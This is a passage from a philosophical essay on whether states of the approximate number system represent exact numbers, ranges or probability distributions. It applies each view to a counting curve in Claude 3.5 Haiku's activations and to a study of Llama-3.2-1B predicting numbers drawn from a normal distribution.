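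Although the activity has spread out, you still take yourself to be in one place. You don't know when you will hit the wall, but you expect to hit it at one particular moment rather than sink into it gradually.

Halberda concludes that the bump provides two signals. One is an estimate of your position, which he thinks may be completely precise. The other comes from the bump's width and indicates how limited your knowledge of that position is. The two can vary separately. For example, fog can make you less certain that a wall is 10 feet away without changing the estimate. He does allow for regular links between them, such as Weber's law. He thinks the same holds for number, duration and other magnitudes.

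Gallistel (2021) similarly proposes, in *The approximate number system represents magnitude and precision*, that the code itself conveys both a number's size and its precision, because brains store the number as a significand and an exponent. Scientists likewise write 4.20 × 10 for a careful measurement and 4 × 10 for a rough one.

Researchers disagree about whether a single display produces a bump of activation on the mental number line. Some think each display activates a whole region of the line. Others think it activates one sharp point, and the bump appears only when we average over many occasions. Halberda says his argument applies in both cases. But a sharp point has no width, so in the second case something else would have to signal uncertainty.

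He also has an argument from learning. If our magnitude representations only ever had fuzzy contents, it would be hard to explain why we don't take the world itself to be fuzzy. A child with only such representations would have no reason to think there is a right answer to how many dots are on the screen. Assuming there is one right answer gives a child who notices that their estimate is unreliable a reason to look again or learn to count.

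### From one true value to one exact content

The wall example supports the claim that we take ourselves to have exactly one position. The precise-value view needs a further claim, that our internal state specifies which position it is. Someone walking with closed eyes might represent either of these:

- There is exactly one distance to the wall, and it is 5.5 feet.
- There is exactly one distance to the wall, and it is somewhere between 4 and 7 feet.

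Both imply that there is one true value, and neither would lead anyone to expect to sink into the wall. A detective who has narrowed a murder down to five suspects can be certain that there was only one killer. A probability distribution fits the example just as well. If you give each of five distances a 20% chance, you are assuming that only one of them is correct. Halberda describes the bump as indicating "possible/likely positions", which sounds more like a distribution than a single estimate.

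The example refutes the idea that a wide bump represents a wide position, but those who think points represent ranges or distributions don't have to accept that idea. The argument from learning has the same limitation, because a child who represents the dots as "somewhere from 35 to 49" also has a reason to look again, provided the child assumes that only one of these numbers is correct.

People can name a single number when asked, but this doesn't directly show that their estimate is exact, because they might be picking the middle of a range or the peak of a distribution. Sanford and Piantadosi (2023), in *Sampling in Approximate Number Perception*, asked for ranges instead. They flashed between 5 and 29 dots for a quarter of a second, and 201 participants typed the low and high ends of the smallest range that they were very confident contained the true number. The average range was 4.9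 to 8.6 for 5 dots and 20.3 to 31.0 for 29 dots.

Sanford and Piantadosi reasoned that if people had only a point estimate, the width of their ranges would not depend on the number. Since the ranges widened as the number grew, they concluded that people represent a distribution even on a single trial. I think this is evidence against a bare estimate with no indication of its reliability. It isn't evidence against Halberda's view, because his second signal also grows with the number and would lead people to give wider ranges. Participants could even have combined an exact estimate with a rule of thumb that large numbers are harder to judge. Sanford and Piantadosi also note that people may construct a range from several samples. Each sample could be an exact value.

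### The argument from imprecision

Some researchers would reject the precise-value view for a more basic reason. They think the approximate number system doesn't represent numbers at all. Their reasoning, which Clarke and Beck call the argument from imprecision, is that numbers are precise and the system isn't. The number 23 is exactly one more than 22, but 23 objects don't reliably put the system in a different state from 22 objects.

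Clarke and Beck reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. A person's weight is precise too, but you can represent Jones's weight as "240 pounds" or as "as heavy as an NFL linebacker". Both descriptions represent his weight, but the first is more precise. The argument therefore needs a premise connecting what a system can represent with what it is sensitive to, and they consider two versions of this premise.

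The *strong sensitivity principle* holds that to represent something, you must be sensitive to all of its essential properties. This would make the argument valid, but it is false. Water is essentially H2O, yet people who know no chemistry can want a glass of water. Gold is essentially the element with atomic number 79, yet people who can't tell it from fool's gold can want a gold watch. Similarly, there is always a third distance between any two, but the visual system's motion detectors can't tell continuous movement from a series of small jumps, so a string of Christmas lights that come on one after another looks like something moving. We don't conclude from this that vision fails to represent distance.

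The *weak sensitivity principle* requires sensitivity to only some of the essential properties. Clarke and Beck find this more plausible, but they think the approximate number system meets it. One essential feature of number is that it depends on what you are counting. The shoes in a closet have one total weight, but they can be counted as twelve shoes or six pairs. The system is sensitive to this feature. When experimenters join dots with thin lines to make dumbbell shapes, people judge that there are fewer items. A small break in each line greatly reduces the effect, even though it hardly changes the area or density of the display. So the system responds to how the display divides into objects, and the weak principle does not require it to respond to the exact difference between 22 and 23 as well.

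An intermediate version would require sensitivity to whatever defines a thing. If precision is part of what defines a number, the argument applies again. Clarke and Beck answer that this version relies on a controversial belief in definitions and is most plausible for concepts that pick out numbers in the standard way, as our concept of seven does. They grant that the approximate number system doesn't represent numbers in that way. Their answer seems right to me as a defense of the claim that the system refers to numbers somehow, but it doesn't explain how a state comes to refer to 23 in particular.

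Carey's version of the objection concerns the natural numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on). Besides making the claim about eight and nine, she argues that the system obscures the successor function, the operation of adding one. Adding one is always the same step, but the system represents five and six as more alike than four and five. Clarke and Beck respond that both points assume the strong principle. Vision is also poor at telling 80 centimeters from 81, and small differences are harder to see between long distances than between short ones, but vision still represents distance.

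The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez sets a stricter standard, arguing that a creature that grasps eight must treat it as categorically different from seven, not just probably different. He calls the cruder ability "quantical" instead of numerical. Clarke and Beck object that he never explains why representing number should require such exactness. They also think the new term hides a real distinction, and illustrate it with a study in which elephants sniffed two covered buckets of sunflower seeds. The elephants usually chose the bucket with more seeds, and their errors followed Weber's law. They might have been judging the number of seeds or only the strength of the smell, and the term "quantical" covers both.

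In a later exchange, Núñez and colleagues said the distinction was really about whether a creature uses public symbols, such as number words. In *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*, Clarke and Beck agree that learning such symbols gives people important new abilities, but they deny that this makes the older capacity non-numerical.

### The same number in a different way

If the approximate number system and the word "seven" can both refer to seven, something other than what they refer to must explain why they are so different. Clarke and Beck appeal to the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between what a representation refers to and its *mode of presentation*, the way it presents that thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, but astronomers had to discover that they do. Similarly, an analog watch and a digital watch can represent the same time in different ways.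 Clarke and Beck propose that number words and the approximate number system refer to the same numbers, and that the imprecision belongs to the system's mode of presentation.

This would suit the precise-value view, because a state could refer to exactly 42 while presenting it imprecisely. But Clarke and Beck don't endorse that view. They say explicitly that the content might be an exact number, an exact number with a level of confidence, an interval, or a probability distribution. Numbers also specify the interval from 35 to 49, so showing that the system represents numbers doesn't show that each state represents a single number.

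Jones, Zahidi and Hutto (2021) reject the appeal to modes of presentation altogether. They think it carries a heavy theoretical burden and has no independent justification for states inside the brain that aren't themselves experiences or beliefs. Clarke and Beck reply that such states can come in different formats, and that translating between them takes computation. They add that when you look at a group of dots, the group looks to *you* to have a certain number of dots, so the representation isn't confined to some part of your brain.

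In *Sizes, ratios, approximations* (2021), Ball argues that what a system represents and how it represents it are less independent than Clarke and Beck assume, which is a more pressing worry here. Suppose a state presents 42 "approximately", and there are 41 dots. If the state is accurate, its content isn't "exactly 42", and the approximation is part of the content. If the state is inaccurate, its content may well be exact, but presenting it approximately makes no difference to when the state is accurate.

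A defender of exact contents should choose the second option. Clarke and Beck seem drawn toward the first, since they welcome the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's suggestion that these states have the form "roughly that many" and don't refer to one specific number. (Lyons, another commentator, likewise locates the imprecision in the content.)

### What the view implies for a count manifold

On the precise-value view, each activation on Claude 3.5 Haiku's counting curve represents an exact count, such as "45 characters since the last line break". The probes' typical error then measures how far the states tend to be from the true count, not how wide a range of counts each state represents.

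The precise-value view makes it easy to describe changes in precision. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* argues that the brain balances the resources needed for precise internal representations against the demands of the current task. If a more demanding task makes someone's estimates of 42 dots less scattered, the state for 42 can keep the same meaning on this view and occur more reliably when there are 42 dots. The same description applies to a network whose later layers estimate the count better than its earlier ones.

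An activation that falls between the average for 42 and the average for 43 is harder to interpret. The continuity of the curve doesn't show that such a point represents 42.4, because the spacing of representational vehicles doesn't determine the spacing of their contents. Digital computers use continuous voltages to represent discrete values, and the discrete symbol "√2" represents an irrational number. Gallistel and Rochel Gelman once argued that the approximate number system represents real numbers, partly because they took its vehicles to be continuous. Clarke and Beck reject this inference, following a reply by Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis.

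Since a line can't have 42.4 characters, a whole-number reading is more charitable to Haiku. But then the curve must have a boundary between "exactly 42" and "exactly 43", and the geometry alone doesn't determine where it is. The nearest-average rule would put it halfway, but a later layer that computes whether "aluminum" fits on the line might in effect put it somewhere else.

If Haiku represents how reliable its counts are, the view also needs something in the network to serve as Halberda's second signal. Vector length is an untested candidate. Without such a signal, Haiku would have only an exact count, usually a slightly wrong one, and no indication of how reliable it is.

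## The view that a point represents a range

On the range view, each state of the approximate number system represents a range of numbers rather than a single number, although noise still affects those states. When 13 dots flash on a screen, the viewer might represent them as "13ish", which would also be accurate of 12 or 14 dots. Lyons (2021) defends a view of this kind in *Contents of the approximate number system*. He thinks the system represents natural numbers and ratios among them, and that the contents themselves are approximate.

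Lyons distinguishes imprecision in the vehicle from semantic imprecision, which belongs to the content. He uses this distinction to pose a dilemma for Clarke and Beck, who hold that the system is imprecise and yet represents numbers, which are exact. If the exactness belongs to the content, then only the vehicle is imprecise. This is the precise-value view, which Lyons rejects partly because it implies so much error. If the exactness belongs only to the target, it explains nothing about the content, since there are exactly 13 dots on the screen even if the viewer represents their number imprecisely.

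In *Sizes, ratios, approximations*, Ball likewise notes that nine items are not eight in number but are roughly eight, so "eight" and "roughly eight" differ in what they represent. He also suggests that Clarke and Beck could reply that the system's states can be more or less accurate. "Eight" would then be slightly inaccurate of nine items and very inaccurate of twenty.

Clarke and Beck point out that they had already suggested intervals such as 5–9 as possible contents, an idea they credit to Ball's *On Representational Content and Format in Core Numerical Cognition*. Intervals involve numbers, and Clarke and Beck say it isn't clear to them what else Lyons might mean by "13ish". This avoids the dilemma, because exact numbers can enter the content as the ends of a range. But it also grants Lyons much of what he wanted, since an interval is an approximate content.

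They add that a range can't account for all of the imprecision. If people who see 10 dots always represented "8 to 12", they should be able to report the midpoint, 10, every time, but they can't. So some of the imprecision must come from outside the content.

This argument assumes that the content has a midpoint to report, which may not be true of "13ish". The conclusion is still right, because recordings show directly that the same number produces different neural states on different occasions. A plausible range view therefore has to combine approximate contents with noisy vehicles.

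### Determinable properties

The distinction between determinable and determinate properties offers a way to take "about 13" literally, rather than as a careless way of referring to some exact number. Scarlet and crimson are determinates of red, meaning more specific ways of being red, and red is itself a determinate of being colored. A red thing must be some particular shade of red, but a representation of it can leave the shade unspecified. If a friend tells you that she bought a red dress, you can represent it as red without representing it as scarlet or crimson.

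Nanay, in *Perceiving Indeterminately*, argues that perception is often indeterminate in this way. In his main example, a scarlet dress lies on a chair in a dark bedroom. As the room gets lighter, the dress looks reddish, then red, then bright red and finally scarlet. Nanay thinks that perception attributes more and more determinate colors to the dress, whereas some philosophers describe the change as growing confidence about its color. He considers his explanation simpler because we need determinable contents anyway, for instance to explain peripheral vision, which can only attribute very unspecific properties, and attention, which makes the properties we attribute to something more specific.

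Nanay extends the idea to magnitudes by treating a range as a determinable of any smaller range inside it. "8 to 12 dots" is then a determinable of "9 to 11 dots", and both are determinables of "exactly 10 dots". The display has an exact number of dots, but the viewer's state doesn't have to specify it.

The philosopher Ned Block uses "precision" for the width of the range that a perception attributes. Seeing a stranger as between 5'8" and 5'10" tall is more precise than seeing the same stranger as between 5'6" and 6'. Block distinguishes precision from whether the range has sharp edges, and from acuity, the ability to resolve details, such as telling two dots from one.

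Block's and Nanay's accounts are compatible, since narrowing a range makes the property more determinate. Width is more useful for number, though, because it lets us compare any two ranges. For example, "30 to 50 dots" is wider than "8 to 12 dots", but it isn't a determinable of the second range, because neither range contains the other.

Du (2025), in *The Unity and Plurality of Vague Perception*, objects that determinable contents don't adequately capture how vague experiences seem to the person having them. Even if that is right, it would not count against range contents in a language model's activations, because we don't identify those contents by how they seem to anyone.

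A more general objection, which Nanay takes from the philosopher John Morrison, is that the possibilities within a range don't all seem equally likely. At dusk, one shade may seem the most likely color of the dress, and shades further from it on either side less likely. Nanay replies that representing a determinable doesn't require treating all its determinates alike. If you ask someone to picture your red armchair, they will tend to picture a shade of red they have seen on armchairs. Similarly, he says, the reddish dresses you have seen make some shades seem more likely than others.

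This reply is less convincing for number. Someone who sees 42 dots and finds 42 more likely than 35 is presumably responding to the display, not to how often they have seen collections of 42 things. The reply also leaves open where the system represents these likelihoods. If they are part of the content, the content is more like a probability distribution than a range. If they aren't, something other than the content has to explain why people find some numbers in the range more likely than others.

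### Intervals, disjunctions and coarse properties

Suppose a state is accurate if there are 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 dots and inaccurate otherwise. Its content could be an interval, "at least 8 and at most 12", or a disjunction, "exactly 8, or exactly 9, or exactly 10, or exactly 11, or exactly 12". It could also be a single coarse property, being tennish in number, which isn't built out of more exact contents.

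We can't tell these apart by checking when the state is accurate, because all of them are accurate for the same displays. They differ in what else the system must be able to represent. The disjunction requires the most, because it is built from five exact contents. A system that could represent it would have exact contents after all, and for a continuous magnitude such as length it would need infinitely many. The interval uses only two exact values, but people who can't reliably pick out 10 seem no better able to pick out 8 and 12 as limits.

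The coarse property avoids this problem. It also matches Nanay's account most closely, since representing a dress as red doesn't involve listing the shades of red. And Lyons could use "13ish" to mean a coarse property instead of an interval or a distribution.

The view that a point represents a coarse property fits less well with Clarke and Beck's claim that the system refers to numbers. In their response, they explain that when perception attributes a property such as being eight in number, it refers to the number eight. They compare this with wishing you were as rich as Jeff Bezos, where you refer to Bezos to specify the property you want, although he isn't that property. A coarse property that isn't specified using a particular number would not involve such a reference. Clarke and Beck therefore have a reason to prefer intervals, even though intervals demand more of the system.

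Disjunctions can also have gaps, as in "exactly 8 or exactly 12". We might expect a system with the parts needed for a disjunction to produce gaps sometimes, but moving a point along a curve only shifts the range up or down. The most likely exception in Claude 3.5 Haiku would be an activation between distant parts of the counting curve. We would need an experiment to find out whether later layers treat such an activation as meaning "one or the other".

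### How wide is the range?

A simple formula makes the view easier to test. Let *m* be the state's best estimate and let *k* set the width of the range in proportion to *m*:

content = [m(1 − k), m(1 + k)]

With k = 0.2, a state with m = 10 represents "8 to 12", and a state with m = 40 represents "32 to 48". The width grows from 4 to 16, but the top of the range is always 1.5 times the bottom, so all the ranges are equally wide on a logarithmic scale. The width of the represented range is proportional to m, just as the spread of errors is proportional to magnitude under Weber's law.

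For m = 4, the range runs from 3.2 to 4.8, and 4 is the only whole number in it. The range view therefore allows exact contents for very small collections without any extra assumption. The number at which exactness ends depends entirely on *k*, so its similarity to the limit on people's ability to keep track of three or four objects at once is weak evidence of a connection. Researchers usually attribute that ability to a different system.

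Since the vehicles are noisy too, a full model needs two parameters. The Weber fraction *w* describes how much the best estimate *m* scatters from trial to trial, and *k* describes how wide a range each state represents.

Comparison experiments can measure *w* but not *k*. If viewers choose the display that produced the higher *m*, the predicted accuracy is the same whether *k* is 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or zero. When *k* is zero, the range shrinks to a single number, as on the precise-value view. So we can't use data on how well people tell 8 from 10, or 50 from 51, to decide between the two views unless we add assumptions about how the contents affect the choice.

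Setting *k* equal to *w* would be arbitrary. The Weber fraction describes a standard deviation, and there is no more reason to take the content to be a range that extends one standard deviation either way than one that extends two. The examples in the literature don't settle the value of *k* either. Clarke and Beck's "8 to 12" for 10 dots gives a *k* of 0.2. Beck's suggested ranges for seven and 27 strokes, 5 to 9 and 20 to 34, give about 0.29 and 0.26, but he offers them only as illustrations.

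Asking people for their ranges helps less than we might hope. In Sanford and Piantadosi's experiment, the average range extended about 27% either side of its midpoint for 5 dots and about 21% for 29 dots. These figures are close to the others, but participants had to be "very confident" that their range contained the true number. If the instructions had asked them to be fairly confident, they would presumably have given narrower ranges. A theory of how states get their contents might set *k* on other grounds, such as how the rest of the system uses the state. (It would also have to say whether the range has sharp ends at all, since "13ish" seems to fade out gradually.)

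Another difficulty is that neighboring points have nearly the same content. With k = 0.2, the state at m = 40 covers the whole numbers from 32 to 48, and the state at m = 42 covers 34 to 50. They share 15 of their 17 numbers, and both would be accurate for a display of 41 dots. But philosophers usually take determinates at the same level, such as scarlet and crimson, to exclude each other, so a dress that is scarlet all over can't also be crimson all over. The analogy with colors therefore suits the relation between a wide range and a narrower one inside it better than the relation between two neighboring points on a curve.

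The overlap matters because people and animals treat such states as ordered. If one display puts a viewer in the state at 40 and another in the state at 42, the viewer will tend to say the second display has more dots. Yet on the range view, both states could be accurate even if the first display has more, for example 45 dots to the second's 38. On the precise-value view, the viewer's choice is easy to explain because 42 is more than 40.

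Defenders of ranges can reply that the viewer compares the ends. "34 to 50" starts higher and ends higher than "32 to 48", so it is the better bet. This always gives an answer if *k* is the same for every state, but it can fail when some displays are harder to see than others. Suppose a hazy display produces the content "30 to 54" and a clear one produces "38 to 42". The hazy display's range starts lower but ends higher, so comparing the ends doesn't settle which is the better bet. Comparing the midpoints, 42 and 40, does settle it, but a system that chooses by midpoints relies on a single best estimate for each display. On the precise-value view, that estimate is the content.

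The system might instead compare the points themselves, for example by choosing whichever display produced the point farther along the curve. This would work even if the ranges the points represent overlapped almost completely. But then the width of the ranges would not help explain the choice, and we would need some other behavior that it does explain.

Haiku's line breaking is a useful case because Haiku has to check the count against a limit. In the aluminum example, the word fits if the line has 41 characters and doesn't fit if it has 42. With *m* = 42 and *k* = 0.2, the content is "34 to 50", which doesn't settle whether the word fits, yet Haiku favored a line break. For the range to rule out 41, *k* would have to be below about 0.024. Either the content that guides the prediction is much narrower than the usual examples of ranges, or the prediction depends on something beyond the range,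 such as which counts within it are more likely.

### Pure magnitudes and imprecise units

Some philosophers respond to the approximate number system's imprecision by reconsidering what kind of thing it represents. In 2010, Tyler Burge proposed that it represents *pure magnitudes*, an idea from the ancient Greek theory of ratios. A pure magnitude isn't specific to length, weight or any other kind of quantity. For example, the ratio of 2 centimeters to 3 centimeters is the same as the ratio of 2 kilograms to 3 kilograms.

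Gross, Kowalsky and Burge (2021), in *Representation of pure magnitudes in ANS*, argue that this is the more economical hypothesis. Their argument, as Clarke and Beck describe it, is that the system doesn't count, match items one-to-one or add one, so it doesn't use the full structure of the natural numbers. They also think perception already needs pure magnitudes for other purposes. When you see how long a piano is, you don't see its length in meters or yards, and they take this to show that perception represents lengths in terms of pure magnitudes.

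Clarke and Beck answer that the piano's length doesn't come in meters or yards, so perception can represent it without units or pure magnitudes. Even if vision did use pure magnitudes for length, it might not use them for number. Children's precision for number and for continuous magnitudes develops along different paths, which suggests the two don't share a code.

Their other objection is that number depends on what we are counting, whereas the general notion of a pure magnitude leaves this out. Gross and colleagues reply that the relevant magnitude is the membership of a collection, which does depend on what counts as a member. Clarke and Beck think this is just another way of saying that the system represents natural numbers.

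The dispute is partly about the dumbbell experiments. Buijsman (2021), in *Second-order characteristics don't favor a number-representing ANS*, suggests that the system for tracking a few individual objects may have interfered, since some displays contained only a few joined pairs. Where there were more, he says, the joined and unjoined displays also differed in non-numerical ways. Clarke and Beck reply that the experiment Buijsman describes as having four circles actually had 12, 24 or 48, and that in some displays all of them were joined. They also cite a study in which the lines were illusory and people still underestimated the total. This study better answers Buijsman's worry about larger displays, because no physical lines joined the items.

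Clarke and Beck's most important objection for the choice between exact values and ranges concerns how fine-grained pure magnitudes are. The Greeks introduced pure magnitudes to cover ratios we now express with irrational numbers, such as the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, so they are at least as exact as whole numbers. If it is puzzling how a noisy state could represent exactly 10, it is no less puzzling how it could represent a magnitude exactly ten times some unit.

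Buijsman tries to fill this gap with an account that doesn't involve numbers and that explains why the system is approximate. He proposes that the system's vehicles represent pure magnitudes with an imprecise unit of measurement. In his later commentary, he connects this with the freedom that measurement theory allows in choosing a scale. That freedom isn't enough to explain the imprecision, because switching from centimeters to inches changes the numbers but leaves every length as exact as before. For the representation to be imprecise, it has to be unsettled which unit applies.

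A stretchy ruler shows how this could work. If the ruler's unit may be up to 20% too long or too short, a reading of 10 units covers 8 to 12 standard units and a reading of 40 covers 32 to 48, the same ranges the formula gave for k = 0.2. An imprecise unit would therefore explain why the range's width grows in proportion to the magnitude, which the formula assumes without explaining.

But to produce the errors that people make, the unit has to stay the same within each display and change from one display to the next. If each of the 40 units had its own independent error, the errors would partly cancel, and the spread would grow only with the square root of the magnitude. If the unit were wrong by the same amount for two displays, the viewer would still rank them perfectly, just as a stretched ruler still shows which of two planks is longer.

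Haiku's average token length is much like an imprecise unit. In a line full of long technical words, tokens tend to be longer than average, and the error grows with the length of the line unless the model corrects for it. In a more mixed line, the errors from long and short tokens partly cancel out. Each activation could still represent an exact count, and so could the states in Buijsman's proposal, which puts the imprecision in the vehicle. To support the range view, we would also have to show that the content covers every value the unit allows.

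## The view that a point represents a probability distribution

On the distribution view, a state of the approximate number system assigns a probability to each possible number of dots. After a flash of 42 dots, the state might assign 10% to 42, about 6% each to 38 and 46, and almost zero to 30. This explains why 42 seems more likely than 35, which a range alone would not do.

A distribution also accounts better for Haiku's line breaking. Unlike the range "34 to 50", a distribution centered on 42 favors a line break before "aluminum", and its width determines how strongly. Haiku gave the line break a probability of 0.79. If this probability came only from uncertainty about the count, the distribution would need a standard deviation of about 0.6 characters, because a normal curve of that width has 79% of its area above 41.5, where the word stops fitting. That is far narrower than the early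 probes' typical error of 5 characters suggests.

### How firing rates can encode a distribution

Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006), in *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes*, argued that groups of neurons encode probability distributions automatically, because neurons respond so variably to the same stimulus. In a simple version of their idea, each neuron has a preferred number and a bell-shaped tuning curve of width τ around it, and its spike count varies randomly around the average that the curve sets. If such neurons cover the scale evenly and all numbers are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns a set of spike counts into a normal distribution over numbers:

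mean = (r1 × s1 + r2 × s2 + …) / (r1 + r2 + …)

SD = τ / √(r1 + r2 + …)

Here r1 is the number of spikes from the first neuron and s1 is its preferred number. Each spike works like one noisy measurement with an error of τ, so more spikes give a narrower distribution. Suppose a dim display and a clear display of the same dots produce these spike counts:

| Preferred number | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 | 54 |
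| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spikes, dim display | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Spikes, clear display | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Both patterns have a mean of 42. With τ = 12, the 9 spikes for the dim display give a standard deviation of 4, and the 36 spikes for the clear one give 2. The bump of activity is equally wide in both rows, and only its height differs. Halberda takes the width as his second signal, but in this code the height encodes the uncertainty.

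Many number neurons have tuning curves that are even on a logarithmic scale. If we use that scale in the formula, the same spike counts give a distribution whose width in ordinary numbers grows in proportion to its center, as Weber's law requires.

Brains may not use this code. Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, propose that the average strength of the response encodes the stimulus, while variation in the neurons' responsiveness reflects uncertainty. In the visual cortex of macaques, they found that this variation changed with the uncertainty of the stimulus, largely regardless of what caused the uncertainty.

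### Decoding a distribution, using it and representing it

The formula shows that someone who knows the tuning curves can calculate a distribution from the spikes, but not that the spikes represent that distribution. Similarly, if we know how often a bathroom scale is wrong and by how much, we can calculate a distribution over your weight from a reading of 70.3 kilograms, but the scale doesn't represent that distribution. *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits* calls this approach "Bayesian decoding" and ties it to the perspective of a later brain area that has to extract the information. This raises the question of whether any later area does extract it.

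The best evidence for number comes from de Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude representations*. Thirty people chose between a certain payoff and a 55% chance of a larger one, with each amount shown as a cloud of coins. The researchers used brain scans taken while the first amount was on the screen to compute a probability distribution over the number of coins. The centers of these distributions correlated only weakly with the true number (below 0.2), but wider distributions tended to have larger errors.

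The width also predicted what people chose. When it was larger, their choices were less consistent and lay farther from those of someone who maximizes expected winnings, by 18.5 percentage points on the researchers' measure instead of 16.7. Noise alone would explain the inconsistency, but the greater distance suggests that people also rely more on their expectations about typical payoffs when their impression of the current one is poor. To do that, the brain must keep some track of how poor the impression is. However, the increase in distance is small, and less consistent choices are also harder to summarize accurately, which can inflate this kind of measure.

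According to *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* (2025), people take the unreliability of their hearing into account when they judge where and when a sound occurred, but they treat their hearing as more reliable than it is. If a state's content were whatever distribution an ideal decoder could calculate from it, nobody could misjudge their uncertainty in this way. The distribution that the rest of the brain relies on is a better candidate for the state's content.

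Even if a system uses the width, its content might still be a single number, with Halberda's second signal alongside it. A best estimate and a width fully specify a bell-shaped distribution, so we would need distributions with other shapes to tell the two accounts apart. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution in the human visual cortex* (2023) reports distributions with two peaks, which one best estimate and a confidence level can't capture. The overall uncertainty decoded from the scans predicted how variable people's judgments were. But to show that the brain uses both peaks, we would want to see people hedge between two particular directions. There is no comparable result for number.

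### Probability in the content or in the attitude

Philosophers have debated a similar question about conscious perception. Suppose you see someone far away who might be your friend Isaac, and you become more confident that it's him as he approaches. In *Perceptual Confidence* (2016), John Morrison argues that your experience itself assigns increasing confidence to the person being Isaac. The main alternative is that only your beliefs have degrees of confidence, and your experience assigns none.

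One argument for Morrison's view is that a glimpse of someone can justify being 70% sure that it's Isaac, and if the experience contains nothing that corresponds to the 70%, it is unclear why that figure is more reasonable than 50% or 90%. Jessie Munton's *Visual Confidences and Direct Perceptual Justification* uses a similar argument to conclude that a visual state consists of a content plus a relation of confidence to that content. Vindrola and Raleigh (2020) examine both this argument and the appeal to how experience feels in *Perceptual experience and degrees of belief*, and still prefer the traditional accounts.

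As Nanay explains, there are two places to put the probability. It could be in the content, so that the viewer's state represents that there is a 10% chance that there are 42 dots. Or it could be in the attitude, so that the state represents with 10% confidence that there are 42 dots, and with other degrees of confidence that there are 41, 43 and so on. Munton puts the probability in the attitude, Sarah Moss has explored putting it in the content, and Morrison is neutral.

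The choice affects how much the distribution view differs from the precise-value view. If the probability is in the attitude, each content is exact, and the imprecision comes from spreading confidence over many such contents. The approximate number system must then be able to represent "exactly 41", "exactly 42" and "exactly 43" to have different degrees of confidence in them. Anyone who doubts that it can do so has reason to doubt this version too.

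If the probability is part of the content, it is hard to say what would make the content accurate. The screen either has 42 dots or it doesn't, so there is no 10% chance in the world for the content to match. Morrison accepts that experiences which assign confidence have no objective accuracy conditions, and that the distinction between accurate and illusory experience becomes less clear. This is a problem for anyone who defines content by its accuracy conditions, unless they score how accurate content is instead of classing it as accurate or inaccurate.

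*Precision and Perceptual Clarity* (2021), by the philosopher Vance, tries to avoid this problem. Vance argues that when we see something blurrily or in dim light, the experience is unclear because its content was selected from imprecise representations. The experience carries information about their precision in the *manner* in which it represents things, so it can assign a probability distribution even though its content isn't probabilistic and has ordinary accuracy conditions. On this account, two viewers could both represent 42 dots, one clearly and one unclearly, and both would be right if there were 42.

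The neuroscientist Rachel Denison objects to the word "confidence". *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience* (Denison 2017) argues that only the outcome of a decision, such as the decision that the person is Isaac, can have a degree of confidence. Morrison's reply, *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization*, puts most of this down to terminology but grants a real disagreement about whether perception categorizes things automatically. In the case of number, the population code above has a precision before the viewer has settled on 42 as the answer, so Denison could accept everything in the table without accepting that the viewer is 10% confident of anything.

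Ned Block objected in 2018 that perception doesn't seem probabilistic. Neurons that prefer vertical motion also respond to horizontal motion, but something moving vertically doesn't look at all horizontal when we look straight at it in good light. If perception represented the whole distribution, we would presumably see some trace of the less likely directions. A common reply is that the brain draws a single sample from the distribution and we experience only that sample. Block thinks sampling explains how we make decisions, not how we perceive. Another reply, from Vance's account, is that we do notice the uncertainty, but as a lack of clarity rather than as a set of faint alternatives.

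The objection has less force against unconscious states and, like Du's objection to determinable contents, has no force against a language model's activations. But if we set experience aside, we also can't appeal to how it feels to watch Isaac approach, so the case for distributions has to rest on what the system does. Morrison later reviews evidence of this kind for human experience in *Third-personal evidence for perceptual confidence* and finds it supportive but not decisive.

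### A language model that reads random numbers

A language model's final output is a probability distribution over the next token, so in one sense every activation in its last layer encodes a distribution, whether or not quantities are involved. *The Shape of Beliefs*, by Sarfati and colleagues, connects these distributions to quantities by giving a model numbers to predict.

Sarfati and colleagues drew whole numbers from a normal distribution and gave them to Llama-3.2-1B as a list (533, 460, 689 and so on). The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so its output directly gives the probability it assigns to each number coming next. At the start, its predictions were spread almost evenly over the whole range. After about 100 numbers, they closely matched the distribution that the numbers came from. They were also smooth, although a histogram of 100 draws with a standard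 deviation of 100 is ragged. The researchers infer that the model is biased toward predicting a bell shape.

As the source's mean varied from 300 to 700 with its standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations in a late layer formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500 produced a second curve, at right angles to the first. The two aren't fully independent, however, because adding a shift along one curve to a shift along the other did not correctly predict the activations for sources that differed in both mean and standard deviation.

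To test whether position on the curve matters, the researchers took activations for a source with a mean of 300 and tried to change the prediction to a mean of 500. They first moved the activations halfway along the straight line toward the average activations for a mean of 700. The predicted mean reached 500, but the spread became much too large. Moving the activations along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100. A third method, which followed the geometry of the trained readouts, preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500.

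Moving along the curve for the mean changes the prediction in the expected way, so the curve is more than a pattern that researchers can find. But what an activation represents could still be exact. A travel guide that gives a city's average July high as 25 degrees, with a standard deviation of 4, makes a precise claim about a spread. In the same way, an activation might represent that the source has a mean of exactly 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100.

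### Spread in the source and uncertainty about it

Some arithmetic shows how little of the spread reflects ignorance. After 100 draws with a standard deviation of 100, the average of the draws is typically off from the source's true mean by 100/√100, or 10. Someone predicting the next number should combine the two:

√(100² + 10²) ≈ 100.5

Uncertainty about the mean adds only half a unit to the spread. Nearly all of the spread comes from the source and would remain even if the model represented the source perfectly.

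*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) makes this division for language models in general. If a model's probabilities match how often things happen, the average uncertainty of its predictions is the sum of the randomness no model could remove and the information this model is missing. But a single prediction isn't enough to separate the two parts. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a model generally needs something more to represent its own ignorance, such as a distribution over distributions or a set of distributions.

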